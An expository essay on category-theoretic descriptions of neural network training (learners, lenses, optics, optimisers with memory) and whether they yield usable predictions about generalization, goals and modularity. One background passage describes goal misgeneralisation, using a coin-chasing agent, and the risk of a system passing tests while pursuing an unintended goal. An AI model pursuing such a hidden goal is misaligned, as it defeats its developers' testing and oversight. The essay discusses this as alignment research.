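# What category-theoretic accounts of gradient learning say about generalization, goals and modularity in trained models

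## Background: gradient training, categories, and a test for usable results

Category theory is a branch of mathematics about composition, in which the end of one process becomes the start of another. It suits neural networks well, because engineers build them by feeding the output of one layer into the next. Since 2017 a small number of mathematicians have used category theory to describe the networks and the procedure that trains them. *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (Shiebler, Gavranović and Wilson, 2021) traces this work to *Backprop as Functor*, by Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras.

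It is less clear what these descriptions imply about trained models. This matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Alignment researchers want to know how a trained model will behave on new inputs, what goals it has learned, and whether it can be divided into parts that someone could inspect separately.

### How gradient training works

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Until these are fixed, the network is a parametrised map, a function P × A → B that takes parameters from P and an input from A and returns an output in B. Training is the search for good parameters in P. For a network that sorts small pictures into two classes, A might contain images of 28 by 28 pixels, each represented by 784 numbers, and B might be the numbers from 0 to 1, which users read as a probability.

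The search needs a score. A loss function compares the network's output with the correct answer and returns a single number, higher for worse outputs; the squared difference is a common choice. Averaging over the training examples leaves a function L(w) of the parameters alone. Its gradient, ∇L(w), lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter rises. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps the other way:

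wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − γ∇L(wₜ)

Here γ is the step size, which the engineer picks. If L is convex (bowl-shaped), any point where the gradient vanishes is a global minimum. The loss of a neural network generally isn't convex. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) explains that convergence results for nonconvex functions usually guarantee only that the gradient shrinks towards zero. The procedure may stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

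Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient. One could instead nudge each parameter in turn and watch the loss, but that takes one more run of the network than there are parameters, which is hopeless for a model with billions of them. Backpropagation exploits the fact that the network is a chain. Write the layers as f₁, …, f_K and the intermediate results as s₁ = f₁(s₀), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole is the product of the layers' Jacobians, where a Jacobian is the table of slopes of each output of a layer with respect to each of its inputs. Backpropagation multiplies from the output end. It starts with r_K, the slope of the loss at the output, and computes

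rₖ₋₁ = Jₖᵀ rₖ

for each layer in turn, back to the input. Every step then handles a single list of numbers and never a full product of tables. The price is memory, since the backward pass needs the intermediate results from the forward one.

A network with two one-number layers shows the whole procedure. Let s₁ = w₁x and s₂ = w₂s₁, with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3, and a single training example with input x = 1 and target 5. The forward pass gives s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 6. With half the squared difference as the loss, L = 0.5, and its slope at the output is 6 − 5 = 1. Going backward, the slope for w₂ is 1 × s₁ = 2. The slope for s₁ is 1 × w₂ = 3, so the slope for w₁ is 3 × x = 3. A step of size 0.1 changes w₁ to 1.7 and w₂ to 2.8. The output is now 4.76 and the loss is about 0.03.

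The first layer needed only the number 3 from the rest of the network. *Backprop as Functor* starts from this observation. It defines a learner as a layer together with its update rule and a rule for sending back a corrected input (a "request"). Later papers recast learners as lenses, which pair a forward map with a backward one.

### Categories, functors and string diagrams

A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for composing arrows. The rule combines an arrow f from A to B with an arrow g from B to C to give an arrow g∘f from A to C. Composition must be associative, so h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f, and each object must have an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged.

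Sets and functions form a category. The spaces ℝⁿ (lists of n real numbers) and the smooth functions between them form another, which *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (Gavranović, 2024) uses as one of its main settings for supervised learning. A smooth layer that turns 784 numbers into 100 is an arrow from ℝ⁷⁸⁴ to ℝ¹⁰⁰, and it composes with any layer that accepts 100 numbers. Because composition is associative, grouping the first two layers of a three-layer network gives the same function as grouping the last two. Parametrised maps P × A → B and Q × B → C also compose, giving a map (Q × P) × A → C that takes the parameters of both.

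A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves composition and identities: F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f), and F of an identity is an identity. Differentiation gives an example if we keep the value of each function along with its derivative. Each smooth function f is sent to the function that takes a point x and a small change v to the pair (f(x), J(x)v), where J is the Jacobian of f. This assignment is a functor by the chain rule. The derivative alone isn't a functor, because the slope of g∘f at x depends on the slope of g at f(x), and the derivative of f doesn't determine f(x).

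If training were a functor from network designs to trained networks, training a composite network would amount to training its parts. This fails because, as Shiebler and colleagues point out, the best weights for a design a₁ need not be the same when it is followed by a₂ as when it is followed by a₃. The outcome of training can therefore fail to respect composition even when the rule for computing gradients respects it.

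Networks also have parts that run side by side. A monoidal category adds an operation for this, written ⊗: from f: A → B and g: C → D it makes f⊗g: A⊗C → B⊗D. With functions, A⊗C is the set of pairs, and f⊗g applies f to one member of the pair and g to the other. Think of one layer reading the left half of an image while another reads the right half. The two kinds of composition have to agree. Placing two-layer stacks side by side gives the same result as placing the first layers side by side, then the second layers, and joining the results:

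(g∘f)⊗(k∘h) = (g⊗k)∘(f⊗h)

String diagrams depict such composites. Boxes stand for arrows and wires for objects. Joining wires end to end composes arrows in series, and stacking one diagram above another composes them in parallel. The result looks like an ordinary block diagram of a network, but *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) shows how to treat it as a formal syntax. Diagrams that differ only in how their pieces are bracketed count as equal, so there is no need to track the laws of a monoidal category separately. A functor then gives the diagram a meaning, box by box.

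Diagrams can also show details that a formula leaves out. Piedeleu and Zanasi give the example of f(g(x), g(x), y), where g takes a lot of computation. The formula doesn't specify whether a machine copies x and runs g twice or runs g once and copies the result, but the two procedures have different diagrams.

### Generalization, goal formation and modularity

Generalization is how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a single training example in which both inputs are 1 and the target is 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 has zero loss. But on the new input (1, 0), the weights (2, 0) give 2, the weights (1, 1) give 1 and the weights (0, 2) give 0. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that it also occurs in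 large networks, where two models can do equally well on the training set using different internal methods and then behave differently on other inputs. Alignment researchers care because most of their current techniques shape the training data, so behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on generalization.

Goal formation is the process by which training gives a model a stable tendency to bring about certain outcomes, which may differ from the training objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation, as one in which an agent performs well by the training objective during training and remains capable in new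 conditions, but uses that capability to pursue a different goal. The worry for alignment is that a capable system could pass every test its developers run while pursuing a goal they did not intend.

Modularity is the degree to which a trained model splits into parts that do separate jobs. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give different results. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) uses wiring, scoring the isolation of a group of neurons as the total strength of the connections inside the group divided by the total strength of the connections inside it and across its boundary. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) use function. They apply a criterion from neuroscience called double dissociation, which requires that disabling one part harms performance on task A but not task B, and that disabling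 another part does the reverse.

Saha and colleagues found that how modular a network appears depends heavily on what counts as a part. They trained recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) on eleven cognitive tasks and compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus as their activation function (the fixed curve that each neuron applies to its total input), and others used tanh. When the parts were sets of neurons, the softplus networks scored 0.59 for double dissociation and the tanh networks scored 0.00. When a part could be a set of directions in the space of neural activity, the tanh networks scored 0.37 after a suitable rotation and 0.47 after a more general linear change of coordinates. Alignment researchers care about modularity because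 separable parts would let them study, change or remove one behaviour without disturbing the rest.

### Four questions for a categorical result

A restatement is a correct description that rules out nothing new about trained models. Rewriting a known fact in a new language easily produces a restatement, which a reader who doesn't know the language can mistake for a discovery. Four questions help to tell restatements from usable results.

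1. Does the statement exclude some trained model that the plain facts of training allow? The plain facts are the network's design, the training data, the use of gradient descent, and the loss it reached.
2. Is it about the trained model, or only about the update rule? A law that every training step obeys may leave the end point wide open.
3. Has anyone measured it? A theorem doesn't need an experiment to be true, but its assumptions may not hold for real networks.
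4. Did the categorical formulation do work that ordinary calculus had not already done?

The statement "a trained two-layer network is the composite of its two trained layers" is a toy example that fails the test. It is true and has a tidy categorical form, but it fails the first question because it is equally true of the softplus networks and the tanh networks, and of an agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the corner where the coin used to be.

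The following invented theorem would pass the test: if a network's string diagram has two branches that meet only at the output, and the network learns two unrelated tasks, it ends up with one task in each branch. This would rule out many low-loss networks, namely all those that spread both tasks over both branches, and it concerns the trained model. Suppose also that the proof relied on the shape of the diagram, that nobody had managed one by calculus, and that researchers then disabled branches in a few hundred trained networks and found the predicted pattern. An alignment researcher could use such a theorem to decide where in a network to look.

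Many true and useful statements lie in between. If the two-weight model above starts at (0, 0), gradient descent keeps its weights equal, because both inputs are 1 and so both weights have the same slope at every step. They finish at (1, 1). This result describes the trained model, rules out (2, 0) and (0, 2), and takes only a minute to check. It is a small example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The argument needs only calculus, so translating it into category theory would add nothing unless the translation covered cases that the original did not.

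### What category theorists want from the theory

The calculus question is a harsh test because this work aims at more than prediction. Much of its appeal is unification. Shiebler and colleagues say that the subfields of machine learning have grown apart in language and method, and they offer category theory as a common language. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, 2026) extends the unification to physics. It presents a single formal syntax with functors to both gradient-based learning and a form of Hamiltonian mechanics, which describes motion through position and momentum. The functor that stores only position recovers gradient descent, with backpropagation as its backward pass.

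A shared language also lets researchers transfer training methods to new settings. A method that needs only a few abstract properties of differentiation will run wherever those properties hold. Researchers have already applied gradient-style training to Boolean circuits, whose wires hold only 0 or 1.

Another aim is to prove that programs are correct. Nearly all of modern machine learning relies on software that computes derivatives, so a proof that this software returns the right derivative is useful even if it doesn't help explain a model's goals. Piedeleu and Zanasi cite a provably sound algorithm for backward differentiation that uses string diagrams as an intermediate step between the programming language and the machine. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Simply Typed Reverse-Mode Automatic Differentiation with Variants* (2026), for example, addresses correctness for programs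 whose data can take one of several forms. Gavranović likewise wants a prescriptive as well as descriptive framework that programmers can implement directly.

People in the field have themselves questioned how much category theory adds to machine learning. In Baez and ebigram's online thread *around machine learning* (2021), the category theorist Jules Hedges wrote that it was "still not clear what the real benefit of this stuff is", and defended it instead as a common language. He suspected that one of the main bottlenecks in machine learning was the analysis, in the mathematician's sense of limits and estimates, and he had seen no evidence that category theory could help with it for very complex networks. Three years later Gavranović distinguished applications of category theory that only give ideas to the theory from those that also gain something new from it. He placed deep learning on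 the borderline, since the categorical account could describe a lot of existing structure but "hasn't quite justified itself with many new insights".

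## The proof that backpropagation composes

Training data give a target only for a network's final output, so a layer in the middle has to learn from signals passed back from the layers after it. In *Backprop as Functor*, Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017, revised 2019) turned this into a question about composition. They asked what it takes to join an algorithm that learns functions from A to B with one that learns functions from B to C, so that the combined algorithm learns functions from A to C.

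### Why chaining needs a request

The obvious description of a supervised learning algorithm consists of a set P of parameters, a parametrised map I: P × A → B, and an update function U: P × A × B → P. The update function takes the current parameters and one training pair (a, b) and returns new parameters. Let a second algorithm, from B to C, have parameters Q, a map J and an update function V.

The two maps compose into J(q, I(p, a)), as parametrised maps always do, but the updates are harder to compose. A training pair for the joined algorithm has the form (a, c), such as an image and its label. The second algorithm can train on (I(p, a), c). The first needs a pair from A × B, but the training pair contains no target in B.

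One could use the first layer's own output as its target, but under gradient descent its error would then always be zero and its weights would never change. Even attaching a layer that copies its input to its output would stop the layer before it from learning, which breaks the identity law of a category. Spivak (2021) describes the obstacle slightly differently in *Learners' Languages*, saying that the three ingredients don't yield an associative update rule. This workaround is associative, but the identity law rules it out.

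Fong and colleagues add a fourth ingredient, the request function, which returns a corrected input for the previous layer to use as its target. A learner from A to B is a tuple (P, I, U, r) consisting of

- a set P of parameters,
- an implementation function I: P × A → B,
- an update function U: P × A × B → P, and
- a request function r: P × A × B → A.

P can be any set and the functions can be any functions of these types, so they needn't involve derivatives and an update needn't improve anything. Two learners count as the same if relabelling the parameters of one gives the other. Without that convention, composition would fail to be associative merely because ((p, q), n) and (p, (q, n)) are formally different.

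To compose (P, I, U, r) with (Q, J, V, s), write b = I(p, a) for the intermediate value and b′ = s(q, b, c) for the second learner's request. The composite has parameters P × Q and these three functions:

- implementation: J(q, b)
- update: (U(p, a, b′), V(q, b, c))
- request: r(p, a, b′)

So the composite runs forward to get b, computes the request b′ using the old value of q, and then updates the first part on (a, b′) and the second on (b, c). In the slides for *Backprop as Functor*, Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2018) summarize this as "composition creates local training data". According to Shiebler and colleagues, this rule was the first categorical description of backpropagation.

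### The theorem and its condition

Learners form a category, **Learn**. Differentiable parametrised maps between the spaces ℝⁿ form another, **Para**, which contains the usual neural networks before training. The theorem gives a functor from **Para** to **Learn**. This functor turns each network design into a learning algorithm, and the algorithm for a composite network is the composite of the algorithms for its parts.

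The functor depends on a step size γ > 0 and a differentiable error function e(x, y), which compares one coordinate x of an output with the matching coordinate y of a target. The theorem requires that, for every fixed x, the slope ∂e/∂x(x, y) be an invertible function of y. This means that every real number is the slope for exactly one value of y.

Let E(p, a, b) be the total error, meaning the sum of e over the coordinates of I(p, a) and b. The functor keeps P and I as they are and adds

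U(p, a, b) = p − γ∇ₚE(p, a, b)

r(p, a, b) = fₐ(∇ₐE(p, a, b))

The update is ordinary gradient descent. In the request, fₐ is the inverse that the condition guarantees, applied to each coordinate. Backpropagation passes slopes from layer to layer, but learners pass targets, so fₐ converts each slope into the one target that would have produced it.

For quadratic error, e(x, y) = ½(x − y)², the slope is x − y. The target that produces a slope g is therefore x − g, and the request becomes r(p, a, b) = a − ∇ₐE(p, a, b). This looks like a gradient step on the input without a step size. Fong and colleagues call the resemblance an artifact of quadratic error.

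### A numerical example

We can treat the background section's network of two one-number layers as two learners, I(p, a) = pa and J(q, b) = qb. Let p = 2, q = 3, a = 1 and the target c = 5, with quadratic error and a step size of 0.1.

The forward pass gives b = 2 and an output of 6, which is 1 too high. The second learner trains on the pair (2, 5):

q′ = 3 − 0.1 × (6 − 5) × 2 = 2.8

Its request is

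b′ = 2 − 3 × (6 − 5) = −1

The first learner now has a training pair of its own, (1, −1). Its output is 2 and its target is −1, so its error is 3:

p′ = 2 − 0.1 × 3 × 1 = 1.7

Differentiating the loss of the whole network, ½(qpa − c)², gives the same new weights, as did backpropagation in the background section. The composite's request is also the same, since the composition rule gives 1 − 2 × 3 = −5 and the whole network gives 1 − 6 × 1 = −5.

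Fong and colleagues interpret a request as a corrected input that would reduce the error if it replaced the layer's actual input. In this example, however, replacing the intermediate value with the requested −1 makes the second layer output −3 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 32. The request overshoots because it subtracts the whole gradient, without scaling it by a smaller step size. For this layer, a request lowers the loss only when q² is below 2. It is safer to treat the request as a way of encoding the gradient, since subtracting −1 from the current value, 2, recovers the 3 that backpropagation would have sent.

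Log-cosh error, ln cosh(x − y), fails the condition. It is smooth and grows roughly like the absolute difference, but its slope, tanh(x − y), always lies between −1 and 1. If the network in the example used this error, the slope to send back would be 3 × tanh(1), about 2.28, and no target for the first layer gives that slope. Ordinary backpropagation would still work, because it sends the number 2.28 itself.

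Cross-entropy, a standard error function for classifiers, also falls outside the theorem, because its derivative is undefined when an output is exactly 0 or 1. Fong and colleagues argue that suitable starting weights and small enough steps keep the values strictly between 0 and 1, where requests exist, but they leave the general case open. In *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021), Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues object that the original paper never justified the condition and that machine learning practice has no such constraint. Their own construction passes gradients back directly and does not require the condition. They also correct a fault in how the theorem treats reparametrised maps as equal. A later version of their work, *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024), keeps both criticisms.

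### The proof is the chain rule

The proof has to show that two procedures produce the same learner. One composes the maps and then applies gradient descent to the result. The other applies gradient descent to each map and then composes the learners.

The proof is almost immediate for the second layer's parameters, q. The layer's error on the pair (b, c) equals the whole network's error on (a, c), so the two errors have the same gradient with respect to q.

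For the first layer, the learner descends the error between its output b and the request b′. The gradient of that error is

Σᵢ ∂e/∂x(bᵢ, b′ᵢ) · ∂Iᵢ/∂p

By construction, b′ᵢ is the target at which the slope ∂e/∂x equals ∂E_J/∂bᵢ, where E_J is the second layer's total error. Substituting gives

Σᵢ ∂E_J/∂bᵢ · ∂Iᵢ/∂p

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of the whole network's error with respect to p. The same calculation with a in place of p shows that the requests agree. The proof is even easier for layers side by side, because their errors add and each gradient involves only its own layer.

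The error function at the hidden layer cancels out in this argument. The request encodes a slope by inverting ∂e/∂x, and the first layer's update recovers the slope by applying ∂e/∂x. The functor in the theorem is also faithful, meaning that it sends different parametrised maps to different learners. This follows immediately because each learner includes the map it came from.

### Cutting networks and tying weights

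The functor preserves composition in series and in parallel, so any way of cutting a network into differentiable parts gives the same update. The parts can be layers, as in the usual account of backpropagation, but they can also be single neurons or a whole branch containing many layers. Fong and colleagues work through an eight-parameter network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. They write down the update for the whole network, then for its two layers, and check that the formulas for a weight in the first layer match.

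The parts can also be smaller than a neuron. With quadratic error, Fong and colleagues build every standard network from three small learners that multiply by a weight, supply a bias and apply the activation function, together with learners that add and copy numbers. The proof covers any differentiable map, so an engineer can put others into the network and train it the same way. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that the basic idea of using training data for the whole to supply training data for each part was to some extent well known.

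Weight tying, in which several parts of a network share one parameter, is a good test of this flexibility. Convolutional networks use it to detect the same shapes in different parts of an image. Fong and colleagues describe it by separating a layer's parameters from its computation. One learner stores and outputs the parameter, and another takes it as an ordinary input. A copying learner can then send one stored parameter to two places. With quadratic error, if the current value is w and the two places request w₁ and w₂, the copying learner requests w₁ + w₂ − w.

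Suppose that both layers of the small network share a single weight w = 2, with the input and target as before. The output is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, which is 1 too low. The slope of the loss is −2 for each use of the weight, so the request from each use is 2 + 2 = 4. The copying learner combines these requests into 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. The stored weight then moves towards 6, to 2 − 0.1 × (2 − 6) = 2.4. Differentiating the loss directly gives the same result, since ½(w² − 5)² has slope −4 at w = 2 and a step of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.4. The rule of adding up the gradients from every use of a tied weight follows from the theorem without a separate proof.

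### One step of training, for any model

Fong and colleagues list separate training of each part of a network as one consequence of the theorem, but this holds only for one step at a time. Suppose each layer in the numerical example kept training on its first pair until it fitted that pair perfectly. The first layer would learn to turn 1 into −1, so p = −1. The second would learn to turn 2 into 5, so q = 2.5. Joined again, they would output −2.5 where the target is 5. Training the parts separately matches training the whole network only if the parts exchange new requests after every step. The theorem is therefore compatible with the earlier point that the outcome of training doesn't respect composition.

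With new requests at every step, the equality holds for a training run of any length, but it doesn't determine where the run ends. In the two-weight model from the background section, a run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while a run that starts at (2, 0) never moves because its loss is already zero. The theorem holds for both runs and for every differentiable model, including models that generalize badly and models whose weights are still random. It describes the update rule and adds no constraints on trained models beyond those that follow from how training works.

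Fong and colleagues report no experiments, which would add little to the proof of an exact identity. Experiments could measure how often real training meets the theorem's assumptions: plain gradient descent, a fixed step size and an error function that satisfies the condition. The common use of cross-entropy already departs from them.

It is debatable whether the categorical formulation adds anything to ordinary calculus, which supplies every step of the proof. The new part is the definition of a learner, which specifies what a component must send back for training to compose and also applies to components without derivatives. This could help someone design training methods, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce one network rather than another.

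Spivak made a similar assessment when he presented the work at the Max Planck Institute in May 2018. The abstract of his talk, *Backprop as Functor* (Spivak, Fong and Tuyéras, 2018), describes the account as "algebraic, not algorithmic" and disclaims any "immediate insight into improving the speed or accuracy of neural networks". His outline lists accuracy and speed among the remaining work, with the note "nothing yet". He hoped to gain a precise description of the structures involved and a way to connect them with other fields.

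### Learners and lenses

The paper did not require a learner to converge on the function it is meant to learn. Fong and colleagues suggested that lenses might supply suitable conditions for learning well. They had already noticed that lenses are a special case of learners, and that learners are a special case of the open games used in categorical game theory.

Computer scientists introduced lenses to keep two sets of data consistent, such as a database and a partial view of it. An asymmetric lens from A to B has a function Get: A → B, which extracts the view, and a function Put: B × A → A, which takes an edited view and the old database and returns a new database. In *Lenses and Learners*, Fong and Johnson (2019) prove that asymmetric lenses embed in learners. A lens is a learner with only one possible parameter value, so it has nothing to update. Get is its implementation function and Put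 is its request function.

They also prove an embedding in the other direction, from learners into symmetric lenses. A symmetric lens relates A and B through a third set S, with one asymmetric lens from S to A and another from S to B. For a learner, S is P × A, the set of parameter–input pairs. The lens to A reads the input and can replace it without changing the parameter. The lens to B has the implementation function as its Get and the update and request functions together as its Put. The embedding preserves composition, so the two descriptions differ in little more than notation.

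Lenses often come with laws, and Fong and Johnson translate two of them into laws for learners. Under the GetPut law, putting back an unedited view changes nothing. For a learner, this means that if the output already equals the target, the parameters stay the same and the request equals the current input. Learners that use gradient descent on quadratic error satisfy this law. However, the law doesn't help us choose between solutions, because in the two-weight model it holds at (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

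The PutGet law requires that an edited view read back exactly as edited. After a single update, a learner that obeyed it would map its own requested input exactly to the target. Fong and Johnson regard this as desirable but too strong for the incremental learning of neural networks. The numerical example violates the law. After the update, the second layer has q = 2.8 and maps its requested input of −1 to −2.8, although the target was 5.

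## Lenses, optics and the programs built from them

Learners send back targets, whereas the lenses used by Cruttwell, Gavranović, Ghani, Wilson and Zanasi send back changes. The network, the loss, the learning rate and the optimiser are all built from these lenses. The construction is concrete enough to program, so we can ask what the software adds to the proofs.

### Lenses and the reverse chain rule

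A lens from (A, A′) to (B, B′) is a pair of maps:

- a forward map f: A → B
- a backward map f*: A × B′ → A′

A and B contain values, while A′ and B′ contain changes to those values. The backward map takes the original input and a change at the output, and returns a change at the input. The lenses that keep databases consistent are the special case where A′ = A and B′ = B.

To compose this lens with a second one, (g, g*) from (B, B′) to (C, C′), run the forward maps in order and the backward maps in the opposite order:

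- forward: a ↦ g(f(a))
- backward: (a, c′) ↦ f*(a, g*(f(a), c′))

The map g* needs to know the input that the second lens received, which is why f(a) appears in the backward formula.

In gradient training, the backward map is the reverse derivative R[f]. For a smooth function, R[f](x, v) = J(x)ᵀv, where J(x) is the Jacobian at x. For example, the function that multiplies two numbers has partial derivatives 2 and 3 at the input (3, 2), so its reverse derivative sends a change v at the output back to the pair (2v, 3v).

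The reverse chain rule gives the reverse derivative of a composite function:

R[g∘f](x, v) = R[f](x, R[g](f(x), v))

This is the backward formula for composed lenses, with R[f] and R[g] in place of f* and g*. The operation that turns f into the lens (f, R[f]) therefore preserves composition, as Cruttwell and colleagues point out. It also preserves identities, so it is a functor. For smooth functions this is again backpropagation, and the proof rests on the chain rule as before. The earlier theorem's condition isn't needed here because the loss isn't part of this functor.

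A reverse derivative category is a category in which arrows can be added and paired, and every arrow f: A → B has a reverse derivative R[f]: A × B → A that satisfies seven axioms. The first four cover sums of arrows, sums of changes, identities and projections, and pairs. The fifth is the reverse chain rule, and the last two concern derivatives of derivatives. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* shows that the first five are enough to describe a training step. None of the axioms involves real numbers, so the theory can apply to circuits.

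### Assembling a training step

A parametric lens is a lens whose forward and backward maps both take parameters. The forward map has the form P × A → B. The backward map has the form P × A × B′ → P′ × A′, so it returns one change for the parameters and another for the input.

Cruttwell and colleagues add three more lenses to turn the model's lens into a training algorithm. These are needed because the model's lens takes a change in its output, whereas the training data contain correct answers, and because it returns a change to the parameters rather than new parameters.

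The loss becomes a parametric lens whose parameter is the correct answer t. If the loss is half the squared difference between the prediction y and t, the backward map takes a number α and returns α(y − t) as the change for the prediction.

The learning rate is a lens that takes in the loss and has no forward output, so the forward pass ends there. Its backward map takes the value of the loss and returns the number α that starts the backward pass. In ordinary training, α is a constant −ε. An engineer could instead choose −ε times the loss, which would give larger steps when the predictions are worse.

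The optimiser's forward map passes the current parameters to the model, and its backward map adds the returned change to them. Plain gradient descent needs nothing more, because the learning rate already includes the minus sign.

The network from the earlier sections, with weights 2 and 3, input 1, target 5 and a step size of 0.1, shows the lenses working together:

1. The optimiser passes on the weights (2, 3), and the model outputs 6.
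2. The loss is 0.5. The learning-rate lens disregards this value and returns −0.1.
3. The loss lens returns −0.1 × (6 − 5) = −0.1 as the change for the prediction.
4. The second layer returns −0.1 × 2 = −0.2 for its weight and −0.1 × 3 = −0.3 for its input.
5. The first layer receives −0.3 and returns −0.3 × 1 = −0.3 for its weight and −0.3 × 2 = −0.6 for the network's input.
6. The optimiser adds the changes, giving weights of 1.7 and 2.8.

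These are the weights that backpropagation and the learners gave. The first layer receives −0.3, a change that already includes the step size, instead of the learner's request of −1.

Ordinary training discards the −0.6 for the network's input. If we fix the weights and attach the optimiser to the input instead, the same components describe deep dreaming, which alters an image to strengthen a network's response to it. If the image is a landscape and the label is "cat", repeated steps make the landscape look more like what the network classifies as a cat. Fong and colleagues had suspected that the inverse in their request function was relevant to deep dreaming. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* finds that a gradient update on the input is enough.

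### Optimisers with memory

Many optimisers use information from earlier steps. To describe them, Cruttwell and colleagues add a state S, which makes the optimiser a lens from (S × P, S × P) to (P, P′). Its forward map U turns the state and the stored parameters into the parameters the model will use. Its backward map U* takes the state, the stored parameters and the change p′, and returns a new state and new parameters.

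Momentum is a simple example. The state s is the previous update, and a constant γ between 0 and 1 determines how much of it to repeat:

- U(s, p) = p
- U*(s, p, p′) = (s′, p + s′), where s′ = γs + p′

Let γ = 0.1 and let the state start at zero. The first step is the one above, and it leaves the state at (−0.3, −0.2). On a second step with the same training example, the network outputs 4.76, and the backward pass returns changes of about 0.067 and 0.041. Momentum adds a tenth of the previous update, which was negative, so the weights move by only 0.037 and 0.021. The output becomes 4.90, whereas plain gradient descent would have reached 5.02.

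*Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* writes the momentum rule with −γs, which would oppose the previous step if γ were positive. This seems to be only a sign convention, since one script in the accompanying Python library, *Numeric Optics*, sets γ to −0.1, and the equivalent script for Keras, a deep learning framework, sets the momentum to 0.1.

Nesterov momentum uses the forward map as well. It sets U(s, p) = p + γs, so the model computes its gradient at weights shifted further in the direction of the previous update. In the example, the second step would use the weights (1.67, 2.78) instead of (1.7, 2.8). Programmers usually handle this look-ahead as a special case, but in the lens description it is a different choice of forward map.

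Adam, another widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each parameter: m for the changes and v for their squares. If t is the number of the current step, its backward map computes

- m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)p′ and v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)(p′)²
- m̂ = m′/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v′/(1 − β₂ᵗ)
- new parameters p + εm̂/(δ + √v̂)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old values lose weight in the averages, ε sets the step size, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The second line corrects for starting the averages at zero. It uses the step count t, so a complete description has to store t in the state along with m and v. The published definition leaves out the step count.

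This language can also describe a whole training run. A training step on a fixed example is a map from P to P, with the example as its parameter. Composing these maps gives a single map from the initial weights to the final ones, with the entire training set as its parameter. Cruttwell and colleagues describe this as a trajectory that depends on the data. The theory can therefore express the trained model, but they prove nothing about where the trajectory leads.

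### Optics and stored information

Composing lenses can repeat a lot of computation. The backward formula contains f(a), which the forward pass has already computed, but *Numeric Optics* follows the formula literally and computes it again. Python groups a chain of compositions from the left. With eight lenses in a chain, the backward pass reruns seven forward maps to find the input of the last lens, six for the lens before it, and so on, for a total of 28. Grouping the chain from the right would need only seven, and would compute the same function because composition is associative.

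An optic makes the stored information explicit as a type M, with a forward map A → M ⊗ B and a backward map M ⊗ B′ → A′. The forward map produces an output and a value to store, and the backward map can use only that stored value from the forward pass. In the blog post *Towards Categorical Foundations of Learning*, Gavranović describes this as data going forward, some intermediate state being saved, and data coming back. A lens is an optic that stores its whole input.

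Wilson (2024), in *CATGRAD*, calls the stored information the residual and shows how it varies between operations. The function x² copies x and then multiplies the copies. Copying is linear, so its residual is empty, and its backward map only adds the two changes it receives. Multiplication must store both inputs. For x = 3 and an output change of 1, the multiplication sends back 3 and 3, and the copying step adds them to give 6, which is the slope of x² at 3.

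In his thesis, Gavranović generalizes this to weighted optics. In an ordinary optic, the backward pass receives exactly what the forward pass stored. A weighted optic lets the two passes use different kinds of storage, and a "weight" specifies how they relate. He treats lenses together with prisms, which are optics that can describe conditional branches in a program. Adding parameters gives parametric weighted optics, which Gavranović offers as a model of neural networks that also has close ties to Bayesian updating, value iteration (a method for planning a sequence of decisions) and game theory.

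This breadth makes the definition useful for unification but less useful for prediction. A result that holds for every parametric weighted optic can't explain why trained neural networks differ from the other processes the definition covers. Singling out some trained networks over others would take further assumptions, for example about the data or the shape of the loss.

Gavranović calls the framework prescriptive because programmers can implement it directly. It specifies what functions to write and how to join them, but not which design to choose or what a network will learn. The thesis also has larger ambitions. Gavranović compares deep learning to alchemy because researchers collect recipes and unexplained phenomena without an agreed theory. He observes that "there is no periodic table of neural network architectures". He also argues that regulators mostly explain a model's decisions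 after the fact, and that holding models to a standard in advance would require a precise formal language. Such a language would help people state a requirement on a model's reasoning, but they would still need a way to check that a trained model meets it.

### A lens library tested against Keras

*Numeric Optics* represents each lens as a pair of Python functions. Composing two lenses in series or in parallel produces another pair, so a programmer who writes `linear >> bias >> activation` gets the layer's backward pass without writing it. A new component needs only a forward function and its reverse derivative.

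The library comes with two sets of experiments, each with an equivalent in Keras. The first uses the Iris dataset, which contains four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. One network has a single layer and another has a hidden layer of 20 neurons. Both train for 400 passes through the data, and the script measures their accuracy on the same flowers used for training.

The second set uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers with three and five filters, each followed by ReLU activation and pooling, and a final layer with one output for each digit. It trains for four passes, one image at a time, and the script reports accuracy on separate test images. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* states that the library and Keras reached "comparable accuracy" on this problem but gives no figures.

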